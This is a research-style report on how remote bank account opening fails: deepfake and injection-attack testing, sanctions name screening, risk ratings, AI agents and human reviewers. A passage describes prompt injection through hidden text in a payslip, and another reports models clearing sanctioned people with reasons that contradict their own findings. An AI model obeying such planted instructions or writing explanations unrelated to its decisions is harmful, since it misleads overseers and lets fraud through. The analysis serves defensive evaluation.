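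The 2025 US Remote Identity Validation Rally gives a more useful comparison because the organisers published poor results as well as good ones. They tested six active liveness systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that three active systems and one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. Only two of the 18, one from Paravision and one from Idemia Public Security, appear to have met the minimum standards for both attacks and genuine users.

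| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Identy.io's system stopped every attack but slightly exceeded the 5% limit for rejecting genuine users. A bank might reasonably choose it anyway if rejected customers can reach a person quickly. Paravision's system would avoid most of those referrals but let through about one attack in 60.

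Only these three companies identified themselves in the liveness results, so a bank that compared only vendors' announcements would miss most of the weak systems.

### How laboratories test for injected video

ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover injected video. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) wrote a separate specification for it, CEN/TS 18099. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), covers how to plan tests of injection attack detection and requires tests with genuine users. It doesn't cover presentation attacks, which fall under the ISO standard. A bank needs evidence from tests of both injection and presentation attacks.

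CEN/TS 18099 grades attacks by difficulty. According to Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), testers weight each attack by factors such as the time and expertise it needs, and the total weight determines its test level. A "Substantial" test covers moderately difficult attacks, and a "High" test adds harder ones.

An attack can become easier as better tools spread, which lowers its weight. A product that passed the Substantial test in 2025 may not have faced an attack that belongs at that level in 2027, so the bank should check a certificate's date as well as its level.

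Several vendors have announced good results:

- Keyless passed at the High level after an audit in July 2025, according to FF News.
- iProov also passed at the High level. Its testers spent 40 days without finding an injection method that worked, as Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reported. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* gives a false rejection rate of 1.3%.
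- Aware's software stopped all 600 injection attempts in a test by the laboratory BixeLab and rejected no genuine users, according to ID Tech Wire (2026).

Independent laboratories did the testing, but the vendors chose to publicise the results, and a company that failed would have little reason to do so. The iProov result is informative because the testers kept looking for any method that worked, and a criminal needs only one, although a gang can search for longer than the testers' 40 days.

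European rules are making these tests more common. The technical standard ETSI 119 461 requires providers that target its "Extended" level of identity proofing to pass at the High level before the end of 2026. iBeta expects an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, to be published in 2027. The HKMA's circular on remote account opening has no equivalent requirement, but a bank can write one into its contract with a supplier.

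### What the HKMA sandbox showed

In October 2026, two banks reported results from deepfake tests in the HKMA's Generative A.I. Sandbox. HSBC said that none of about 20 deepfake attempts got past its controls, and Ping An Digital Bank reported detection accuracy above 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*. The article notes that the banks disclosed too little about their methods for outsiders to compare the systems or predict how they would perform elsewhere.

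**HSBC's 20 attempts.** A system can stop 20 fakes in a row and still have a fairly high error rate. If each fake has a probability *p* of passing, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)^20. The largest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from near zero to 14% (about one fake in seven). HSBC would need 299 attempts without a success to lower the upper limit to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

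Aware's 600 attempts give an upper limit of about 0.5%, which is much stronger evidence. But the laboratory used 10 kinds of fake and four methods of attack. If it divided the attempts evenly among the 40 combinations, each had only 15 attempts, and the upper limit for any one combination would be about 18%. The limit for a single combination matters because a criminal who knows which one works can keep using it.

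Ping An's 96% is an accuracy figure, meaning the share of all decisions that are correct, so it combines missed fakes with false alarms. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 selfies, 100 of them fake, and the system is right 96% of the time for both fake and genuine faces. It catches 96 fakes and misses four, but it also flags 3,996 of the 99,900 genuine customers.

Only about one in 43 flagged customers would be a fraudster, so the bank could not sensibly refuse everyone the system flagged. Its reviewers would spend nearly all their time on honest people. Even if the bank removed human sign-off for applications the system didn't flag, reviewers would still have more than 4,000 cases to check.

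If Ping An tested equal numbers of fake and genuine faces, a system that caught 92% of the fakes and never flagged a genuine customer would also score 96%. Software that accepted every selfie would be 99.9% accurate among the 100,000 applicants, because only 100 are fake. To judge the software, the bank needs separate figures for how often it misses fakes and how often it flags genuine customers.

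The HSBC and Ping An trials are useful early tests. etnet's *滙豐：於金管局GenA.I.沙盒成功試驗GenAI手語翻譯及深偽偵測用例* (2026) quotes an HSBC manager describing the sandbox as a place to test and improve a system before considering wider use. The published figures are too limited to support removing human sign-off. The figures also concern deepfakes in general or manipulated selfies, while the 2025 police cases depended on altered cards.

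### When one method works many times

An error rate may not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose criminals submit 1,000 applications and each independently has a 1% chance of success. The bank would expect to open about 10 bad accounts and rarely more than 20.

Now suppose that all 1,000 applications use the same new forgery, which has a 1% chance of defeating the software every time and a 99% chance of never defeating it. The expected number of bad accounts is still 10, but the bank will usually open none and occasionally open all 1,000. An average error rate does not measure this risk, which is called correlated failure.

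Correlated failures also mean that several checks may be little safer than one. Suppose a fake has a 2% chance of passing the liveness check and a 1% chance of passing the face match. If the failures were independent, one fake in 5,000 would pass both. But a good injected video of Ms Wong looks live and looks like her, so a fake that passes the face match will probably also pass the liveness check. The chance of passing both could therefore be close to 1%, or one fake in 100.

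Checks add more protection when they rely on different evidence. An injected video doesn't help a criminal produce the signed data from Ms Wong's identity card, or send money from an account in her name at another bank. A second face matcher that examines the same selfie adds much less protection.

The same problem can affect several banks, especially if they buy from the same supplier. The October 2025 group succeeded in 19 of its 23 applications across seven banks and payment platforms, so its method probably did not depend on a fault at one institution.

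The damage at a single bank depends on how fast criminals can apply and how long the method goes unnoticed:

bad accounts = applications per day × share that succeed × days until the bank stops the method

A gang that submitted 20 applications a day with an 80% success rate would open 224 accounts in two weeks, or 32 if the bank caught it after two days. Software can look for linked applications by comparing them, since the same phone, address or background may appear in applications under different names.

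Human sign-off limits the damage partly because people are slow. A reviewer may also notice the same room behind three applicants, but she may approve a forged card every time if it looks genuine to her. A bank can get some of the benefit of that slowness without a reviewer by capping the number of accounts the system may open each day. The cap limits the loss even before anyone discovers the fraud method, but on a busy day it will also make some honest customers wait.

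## Errors in name screening, risk rating and AI agents

A bank can know who Ms Wong is and still wrongly accept or refuse her. Name screening can confuse her with a stranger or miss that she is on a sanctions list. Her risk rating depends largely on what she says about herself, and the bank may never learn that the rating was wrong. AI agents can take over much of the analysts' work on screening and risk rating. In a November 2026 test of that work, language models saved a lot of effort but cleared about one in 50 sanctioned people instead of passing them to an investigator.

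### How software compares names

Hong Kong's Security Bureau keeps the lists of terrorists and their associates, and the Commerce and Economic Development Bureau keeps the lists of people under United Nations sanctions, according to the Law Society of Hong Kong's *Targeted Financial Sanctions*. In its *sanctions related notices updates*, the HKMA asks banks to keep a database of these names and to check existing customers against new names as soon as practicable. Banks add lists of politically exposed persons, usually from commercial suppliers.

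Missing a match is more serious on some lists than on others. A bank generally can't open an account for a sanctioned person, but it can open one for a senior foreign official if senior management approves.

Screening software first removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and punctuation. It then scores the applicant's name against every name on the lists. One simple score is

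*s* = 100 × 2*m* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of letters in the two names and *m* is the number of letters they share in the same order. Identical names score 100. The bank chooses a threshold, perhaps 85, and the software raises an alert for any pair that reaches it. An analyst then compares dates of birth and other details, and either clears the alert or passes it to an investigator.

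### One Chinese name in several spellings

Chinese names are hard to screen because the lists often give them in Latin letters, and the spelling depends on where the person comes from. Suppose Ms Wong's full name is 黃美玲. It appears on her Hong Kong identity card as Wong Mei Ling, after the Cantonese pronunciation, but in Pinyin, the mainland's system, it is Huang Meiling. Another common surname, 王, is also Wong in Hong Kong but Wang in Pinyin.

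The table compares "Wong Mei Ling" with four invented list entries, ignoring spaces.

| List entry | Chinese name | Same Chinese name as Ms Wong's? | Score | Result at a threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Meiling | 王美玲 | No | 91 | False alert |
| Wong Wai Ling | 黃慧玲 | No | 82 | No alert, correctly |
| Huang Meiling | 黃美玲 | Yes | 78 | Missed |
| Ng Bee Leng (a spelling found in Singapore) | 黃美玲 | Yes | 60 | Missed |

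The software flags a woman with a different surname and misses two entries with exactly Ms Wong's name, spelled differently. If the bank lowers the threshold to 75, it catches Huang Meiling but also gets an alert for Wong Wai Ling. It would have to lower the threshold to 60 to catch Ng Bee Leng, and analysts would have to clear many alerts for unrelated Wongs. The bank could instead have the software try every known spelling of each surname, which finds more of the right people but also produces more false alerts.

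Comparing Chinese characters would settle this example if the software treats the traditional 黃 and the simplified 黄 as the same. The bank can read the characters from Ms Wong's card, but the list may not include them. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) covers about a million records of people, companies and other entities from 293 sources. Only 0.40% of the records had a main name in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script, and 13.8% listed an alias.

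Matching characters would not prove that two records describe the same person either, since many women are called 黃美玲. Smith and colleagues describe two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The men have different fathers and identity numbers, but a rule-based matcher scored the pair 0.98 out of 1.

### Tests of name screening

Smith and colleagues compared that rule-based matcher with language models on pairs of records that analysts had already judged. The rules missed 0.6% of the true matches, but about 16% of the matches they reported were wrong. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, missed 0.9% of the true matches, and about 1% of the matches it reported were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer Anthropic model, also had about 1% of its reported matches wrong but missed 8% of the true ones.

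Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95% on F1, a common measure that combines missed matches and false alerts, while the rules scored 91%. A bank that chose its screening software by F1 would have picked the model, even though it missed about 14 times as many true matches as the rules did. For sanctions screening, the bank should consider missed matches first and false alerts second.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) is the most useful test for a bank that wants AI to clear its alerts. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 fictional customers, 1,200 of them based on real people from the British and EU sanctions lists. Some names were spelled as a Turkish bank would spell them. A conventional matcher with a threshold of 85 raised the alerts. Three language models then decided which to clear under a written policy, which allowed them to clear an alert only if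 the dates of birth clearly conflicted or the names were really different.

The matcher found every sanctioned person whose name was spelled as on the list, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names and 90.5% of those with Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names. Adding a neural network that compared names across scripts raised these figures to 74% and 96%. These results are the closest measured parallel to the problem with Chinese spellings, although the rates for Chinese names could be quite different. Regulatory Alerts' *Sanctions regulation in Hong Kong* reports that the HKMA issued a thematic review of banks' screening systems in March 2026.

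The matcher alone missed 83 of the 1,200 sanctioned people, and neither a model nor an analyst could have corrected this, because no alert for those people ever reached them. The models' own mistakes came on top:

| Who decided the alerts | Sanctioned people wrongly cleared, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers sent to an investigator, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that checked only dates of birth | 0 | 24.4 |
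| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0.6 |

Before the test, Huyut set a safety standard that a model's miss rate could be at most two percentage points worse than the rule's, allowing for chance. At first all three models passed. Huyut then found that 21 of the fictional customers had faulty dates of birth that conflicted with the list. The rule had cleared them, as the policy required, but the analysis had counted those clearances as misses. Once Huyut left those customers out, the rule had no misses and none of the models met the standard. Faulty records could also mislead a bank that runs its own trial, since 21 among 12,200 were enough to reverse the result here.

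Some of the errors look avoidable. Nearly all of DeepSeek's misses involved dates that differed slightly, for instance because someone had swapped the day and the month, even though the policy told the model to ignore such differences. Smith and colleagues had seen language models make the same mistake. Gemma mostly went wrong on names, treating typing errors or a changed word order as a different name. Huyut suggests letting a rule compare the dates and a model judge only the names. That seems sensible, but nobody has tested it. The models were also fairly small, so a bank can run them on its own computers, and their reasoning mode was switched off. Stronger models may do better.

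The saving in work matters to banks. The HKMA referred to "excessive false positive alerts" in its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). But Gemma saved the most work by clearing the most alerts, and those included every sanctioned person it let through. Huyut therefore wants people to check samples of the cleared alerts as well as the ones the model passes on. From July 2027, European Union law will allow a bank to let AI decide whether to take on a customer only with "meaningful human intervention". Hong Kong has no such rule for ordinary customers.

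### How a risk rating goes wrong

A name alert at least has a right answer, since Ms Wong either is the woman on the list or isn't. A risk rating is a forecast of how she will use the account. Many banks build it from a points table, and a much simplified one might look like this:

| Question | Ms Wong's answer | Points | An answer that scores more | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Accountant | 1 | Owner of a shop that takes mostly cash | 3 |
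| Source of funds | Salary | 1 | Cash takings | 3 |
| Residence | Hong Kong | 1 | A country with serious corruption | 3 |
| Purpose of account | Salary and savings | 1 | Payments to and from several countries | 3 |

Ms Wong scores 4, which is low risk if the bank treats up to 5 points as low, 6 to 8 as medium and 9 or more as high. An honest Hong Kong shopkeeper who wants an account for savings scores 8, which is medium risk. A mule who claims to be an accountant scores 4, the same as Ms Wong, and is also rated low risk.

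False answers are therefore one source of error, and a more sophisticated model does not remove it unless the bank gets evidence from somewhere other than the applicant. The points can also be wrong. Perhaps shopkeepers should get 2, and students, whom gangs recruit as money mules, should get more than they do. An answer that was true in March may also be out of date by September, if Ms Wong has since lost her job and started receiving money for a friend.

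The bank discovers few of these errors. An honest customer rated high-risk gets extra questions and perhaps a refusal, but no later event proves that she was harmless. The bank learns that it wrongly rated a launderer low-risk only if someone catches him, and it watches low-risk customers less closely.

This can make a poor rating look good. Suppose a bank has 5,000 high-risk customers, of whom 1% launder money, and 95,000 low-risk customers, of whom 0.2% do. There are then 50 launderers in the first group and 190 in the second. The bank monitors the first group closely and catches 30 of its launderers (60%), but it catches only 19 (10%) in the second. In the bank's records, high-risk customers appear 30 times as likely to launder money as low-risk customers, when they are actually five times as likely. Nearly four-fifths of the launderers are rated low-risk, and the bank knows of only 19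 of them.

A classifier trained on these records will learn the exaggerated difference. To measure the true difference, the bank would have to investigate a random sample of low-risk customers as thoroughly as high-risk ones. No one in Hong Kong or elsewhere appears to have published a figure for how often banks' ratings of new customers are wrong.

One response is to rely less on the first rating. The HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) includes case studies of a global bank's "dynamic risk assessment" and a regional bank's "dynamic risk monitoring model". Dynamic rating generally means revising a customer's rating as the bank sees how she uses the account. That could catch Ms Wong's change in September, but it can't help the bank decide on a Sunday night whether to open the account.

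### What changes when an agent does the work

In the processes described so far, software produces scores and an analyst interprets them. An AI agent can also do the analyst's work by opening the list entry, reading the applicant's documents, searching the news, clearing the alert and writing the reason for approval. Hong Kong's larger banks have already given the HKMA their plans for using AI against financial crime, according to its circular *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), which also announced a June workshop on agents. The MPFA, Hong Kong's pension regulator, includes "A.I.-enhanced due diligence verification" among the proposed uses in its *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++*, a joint trial programme.

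An agent that misreads a document can clear a sanctioned person even if the rest of its reasoning is correct. Suppose a sanctioned woman born in 1981 sends a blurred scan, and the agent reads the year as 1991. It finds a ten-year conflict with the sanctions list and clears the alert. Reading errors would add to those in Huyut's test, where the models received typed dates and still compared them wrongly in 1.5% to 1.7% of alerts.

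An agent can also write a reason that has little to do with its decision. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly noted that the names were variants and the dates were compatible, but cleared the alert anyway. A supervisor who skimmed the explanation would have found nothing wrong. A simple program can catch this kind of error by checking whether the decision follows from the findings.

Invented evidence is harder to catch. An agent might write that the applicant's employer confirmed her job when nobody contacted the employer. Designers try to prevent this with instructions. For example, the customer-check agent in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) is told to treat its database tools as the only source of truth, avoid speculation and point out missing information. These instructions probably help, but the model may not always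 follow them. It would be safer for separate software to look up each stated fact in the bank's records and refer the application if any fact is missing.

The third danger is that an applicant could hide instructions to the AI in his documents, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it may treat part of that material as an instruction. A fraudster could add a line to his payslip, in white letters on a white background, saying that the compliance department has already verified him and that no further checks are needed. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but a text-recognition program might pass it to the model, which might follow it. An ordinary face matcher or points table isn't vulnerable because it doesn't follow written instructions.

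In the American deployment, Guda and colleagues used other software to extract the few fields the check needed, remove free text and replace personal details with codes, so the model never received a whole document. This gives an attacker much less text to manipulate, but he can still put something misleading in a field the model reads, such as his employer's name. Guda and colleagues propose a later check that compares the factors behind each decision with those the bank's policy calls for. This would expose an injected instruction that made the agent skip a required step, but not one that led to an outcome the policy allows, for example by making a risky applicant look like an ordinary employee.

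Restricting the agent to a few fields also left it unable to resolve unusual cases that depended on the rest of the document, so those cases went to people.

### How errors add up over several steps

Suppose an agent takes ten steps to process an application, each step is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

so roughly one file in ten contains a mistake. To reduce that to one in 100, the bank would need each step to be right about 99.9% of the time.

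If mistakes are independent, 9.6% of files would be affected, close to the worst case of 10%, in which no file has more than one mistake. If all the mistakes fell in the same files, it would be 1%. The assumption that all steps are equally accurate matters more for deciding what to fix. Nine steps at 99.9% and one at 90% give a total of about 89%, nearly the same as before, but the bank could prevent most of the mistakes by improving or removing the one bad step.

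The larger limitation is that a mistake in a file does not always lead to a wrong approval. Most applicants are honest, so if the agent misreads Ms Wong's job title, the bank will probably still be right to accept her. Other mistakes lead to an unnecessary referral. A later step may also correct an earlier one, for instance if a rule compares the date of birth the agent recorded with the one on a passport chip. But one mistake at a critical step is enough for a sanctioned applicant to be approved, and a criminal can look for the step that fails most often. The 90% figure is therefore a reason to have few steps and to check the important ones separately, rather than an estimate of how many bad accounts a bank would open.

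Agents can take many more than ten steps. *AMLBench* (2026), a test of money-laundering investigations on blockchains, lists cases in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made between 19 and 354 calls. If each call had a 99% chance of success, all 354 would succeed only 3% of the time. The formula overstates the risk of failure in this kind of work because an agent can repeat a failed search. Opening a current account should also need far fewer steps. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly errors build up in account opening.

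### Results from a live system and a prototype

The American system is the better evidence on speed because it handled real applicants. About four in five cases finished the same day, but that share excludes roughly one applicant in nine, who could not enter the process because they lacked either a working phone number or email address for the security codes. Out of 900 applicants, 100 would be shut out and 640 would finish the same day, or 71% of the total.

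Guda and colleagues do not report the rate of wrong approvals, fraud losses, or a comparison of the agents' decisions with those of the staff who previously did the work. They prove mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the bank can tell from a case number alone whether the agents followed five controls, such as using only approved tools and the current policy. They state that a complete record may still contain a wrong decision. The proof would therefore help a bank explain to the HKMA how it accepted an impostor, but would not help it estimate how many it has accepted.

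The system's own monitoring missed the outdated policy that led these agents to demand unnecessary checks, and internal auditors discovered it instead. The error made the agents too strict, but if the bank had been adding a check, an outdated policy would have made them too lenient.

*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype built over eight weeks with a Danish start-up that was applying for a licence to provide crypto services. Its agents covered customer checks, monitoring, investigation and reports of suspicious transactions. The data came from 816,227 trades in digital collectibles linked to games, which produced about 3 million alerts. The prototype could prepare a case and draft the report in under a minute, compared with an industry estimate of about two hours for an analyst.

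Compliance specialists evaluated the system in walkthroughs, judging whether its explanations were useful. Axelsen and colleagues did not aim to measure how accurately it detected crime, and they had not used it at scale, so their estimate that it could cut the work by more than 98% is a projection. Like Huyut, they concluded that fixed rules should handle the checks with definite answers before a language model is used. They also called fully replacing human oversight unrealistic at that point, partly because errors might compound over long chains of checks. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so that judgment may be out of date, but showing this would require a measured rate of wrong approvals, which neither project produced.

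## What human reviewers catch and miss

Human sign-off makes an approval safer only if reviewers catch mistakes that the software misses. Experiments give little reason to expect this when reviewers compare strangers' faces, because people make more mistakes than good software and tend to accept its errors. Reviewers may be more useful when they can question the applicant or check facts outside the file, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

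### Comparing strangers' faces

People tend to underestimate how hard it is to match strangers to photographs, because they recognise friends even in bad ones. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office who did this as part of their job. Students walked up to the officers' desks, and the officers had 10 seconds to decide whether each student was the person in a photograph on a laptop. The photograph showed either that student or one who looked similar. Officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones.

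The test was in some ways easier than real work, because the photographs were only a few days old and the experimenters chose each lookalike from just 17 students. Officers with longer service were no more accurate. White and colleagues suggest that this is because officers rarely find out whether they were right. A bank reviewer has the same problem, since an impostor she approves will not report the mistake.

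In the earlier example of 100,000 genuine customers and 200 impostors with strangers' cards, reviewers with these error rates would reject 6,000 genuine customers and accept 28 impostors. A face matcher at NIST's recommended limits would reject 1,000 genuine customers and accept an average of 0.02 impostors. The comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because the impostors in their test were lookalikes. But even if the 200 impostors were similar to the cardholders in age, sex and race, the software would accept an average of only about 0.22.

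Reviewers do even worse when they have to search a list of faces. A bank might compare an applicant's face with those of its existing customers to find someone who has applied under several names. In a similar task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), people judged lists of real passport photographs that software had picked out as possible matches, and they made a mistake on about half of the lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better than untrained students.

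Some people are much better at matching faces than others. A few of the Sydney officers scored 100% on face-matching tests where guessing would give 50%, while others scored below 70%. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 97% on a difficult test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. A bank that wants reviewers to compare faces should therefore test candidates instead of relying on their experience.

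Specialists may even improve on an algorithm. Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, compared the two and combined their judgments. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, cite it as evidence that algorithms rival trained examiners and that combining independent judgments improves results. Those algorithms are at least eight years old, so adding an examiner to one of today's algorithms could bring a much smaller gain. Forensic examiners can also spend weeks on a comparison, which no bank would allow for opening a current account.

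The findings about ordinary reviewers should still hold, because they concern human perception. Face-matching software has improved a great deal since 2014, so the gap between the software and these reviewers has probably widened.

### When impostors are rare

In many face-matching experiments, half the pairs show two different people. Bank reviewers see a far smaller share of impostors, which makes them more likely to miss one. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only one in ten was.

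The reason seems to be that reviewers, like software, have a threshold for accepting a match, but theirs shifts. After a long run of genuine customers, they need to see a bigger difference between two faces before they call someone an impostor.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found the same effect in people who checked identity cards for a living. Their first experiment included only 24 professionals, but two further experiments gave similar results. They also report that earlier attempts to eliminate the effect, including warnings, extra time to reconsider and periods when fakes were frequent, had failed. In an earlier study, telling people after each decision whether they were right made the effect worse, perhaps because they learned that almost every card was genuine.

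Real-world fakes are even rarer. *You shall not pass* (2020) estimates that fewer than 1% of passengers present one, and argues that laboratory results therefore understate the problem. At a bank that already uses software, the only impostors who reach the reviewer are those the software missed. If the software passes 90,000 genuine customers and 11 people with forged cards, about one file in 8,200 contains a forgery. A reviewer who handles 200 files a day would see one roughly every eight weeks.

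People got considerably worse at spotting mismatched faces over a single long session in experiments cited by Fysh and Bindemann (2018) in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. *Face matching in a long task* (2015) tested enforced rest and desk switching, but neither kept accuracy up.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one should question it. Howard and colleagues measured a form of it by giving volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. For some volunteers, the researchers labelled each pair "same person" or "different people" and said that the labels came from either a computer or another person. Half of these volunteers saw one label on a given pair and half saw the opposite label, so the labels gave no real information.

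When the label read "same", volunteers wrongly matched 25% of pairs of faces that belonged to different people. They wrongly matched 17% when it read "different" and 19% when there was no label. Whether they thought a computer or a person had supplied the label made no difference. They could still tell faces apart about equally well, so the label apparently changed how readily they declared a match, without distracting them. The experiment used no algorithm, so better software has not made the result out of date.

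The bias grows when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm when masks covered part of the face. Other parts of a file can have a similar effect. Trinh, Dunn and White (2022) found in *Verifying unfamiliar identities* that people were more likely to call two faces a match after seeing two matching names. An impostor's file will usually contain matching names, a complete form and a pass from the face matcher, all of which push the reviewer towards approval.

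Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer is an obvious remedy, but it can still leave them less accurate than the machine. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used this procedure with 129 people and 78 pairs of faces. Participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated system's answer, and then gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, still well below the 92.3% they would have scored by copying the system every time.

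Participants were also poor at telling when to trust the system. Those whose first answer was a guess switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. Those who were certain switched on 6.7% of each. The system made only six errors, so the figures for its mistakes are less reliable, but there is no sign in them that people could recognise those mistakes.

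Mueller and colleagues used a real face matcher that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs, and told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. No participant matched its perfect score, because people overruled some of its correct answers. Participants who saw only a verdict became more inclined to say "match" than those who also saw the similarity score, although both groups were about equally good at telling faces apart. A bank should therefore show reviewers the score, so they can see which matches barely passed.

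### Spotting deepfakes

On average, people are not much better than chance at recognising deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. According to the preprint, *As good as chance*, people were right 55.5% of the time overall, with 57.3% for video and 53.2% for images. The margin of error for each figure included 50%. Training, AI support and other aids raised accuracy to 65.1%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covered only still faces. Average accuracy was similar, at 56.1%, and was 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection.

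These averages depend on the fakes that researchers used, many of which came from older generators. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on images from five generators, with each person tested on only one generator. Newer fakes were not necessarily harder to spot. The table gives results for people who judged one image at a time, then watched a short video and did practice questions about the typical faults of the generator they were tested on.

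| Generator | Year | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 58% | 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 70% | 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 82% | 94% |

People noticed without help that images from the two newest generators often looked too perfect. General training about deepfakes worked less well, and after it, accuracy on Stable Diffusion images fell from 88% to 81%. The benefits of training lasted at least five months.

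The results are encouraging for banks that keep their reviewers informed about current fakes, but they probably overstate what a reviewer would achieve. Half the images were fake, and Guo and colleagues did not retouch the generators' output or discard the bad attempts, as a criminal could. The faces were also entirely invented, but an impostor needs a face that resembles a particular person, or a portrait that blends two people and sits under the security pattern of an identity card.

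People may be better at detecting fakes in video than in still images. In *Is this real?* (2026), people did no better than chance on images but beat a detection algorithm on video, though a bank's current software may be better than that algorithm. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants were 72% accurate on deepfake videos and 79% accurate on real ones. They were equally confident about both, so a bank cannot rely on reviewers' doubts to determine which cases get referred.

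Face-matching ability also seems to help people spot AI-generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that super-recognisers were better at this than other people.

### When people and AI do worse together

The face-matching results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

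Adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone when AI was better at the task (*g* = −0.54), but people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at it (*g* = 0.46). In one set of experiments, AI recognised fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, but people with AI's help reached 69%. With photographs of birds, AI scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

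Most of the AI in those experiments is now obsolete. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found that humans and AI together again did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figure is less certain. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average can predict the result at a particular bank.

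There is still a good argument for sign-off, because these averages count every kind of mistake, and a bank may care much more about letting in an impostor than about turning away an honest customer. If an account opens only when both the software and the reviewer approve, the reviewer can catch more impostors or refuse more genuine customers, but she cannot let in anyone the software has rejected.

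When forgers are rare, a reviewer can turn away many genuine customers for each forger she catches. Suppose she sees the 90,000 genuine customers and 11 forgers from the earlier example, rejects 6% of the genuine customers and catches half of the forgers. She turns away 5,400 genuine customers to stop five or six forgers, or nearly 1,000 for each one. In practice, she would probably grow more lenient because she sees so few forgers, and would then reject fewer genuine customers but miss more forgers.

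The protection also disappears if the bank lowers the software's threshold because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. The software would then pass more impostors to a reviewer who is worse than the software at recognising them.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having both do the same task. In the 2026 analysis, performance was better when they handled different parts of a job, but this finding was exploratory and other features of those experiments may explain it. For account opening, software would compare the faces and the reviewer would do a different task.

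### What reviewers may do better

A human reviewer can ask unplanned questions. If an applicant claims to be an accountant at a small firm, the reviewer can call him and ask what the firm does or why he needs another account. She may know that the firm closed last year. She may also spot a new pattern, such as several applicants appearing in the same room.

These abilities matter because they could expose people whom a face comparison cannot stop, namely money mules and impostors who use forged cards with their own portraits.

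The evidence for these abilities is mostly opinion and observation. Howard and colleagues state that people can detect suspicious behaviour, but they did not test this. The HKMA's 2020 review found manual checks useful but gave no rates. The internal auditors who found the outdated policy in the American deployment caught a pattern of errors, but they were not signing off individual applications.

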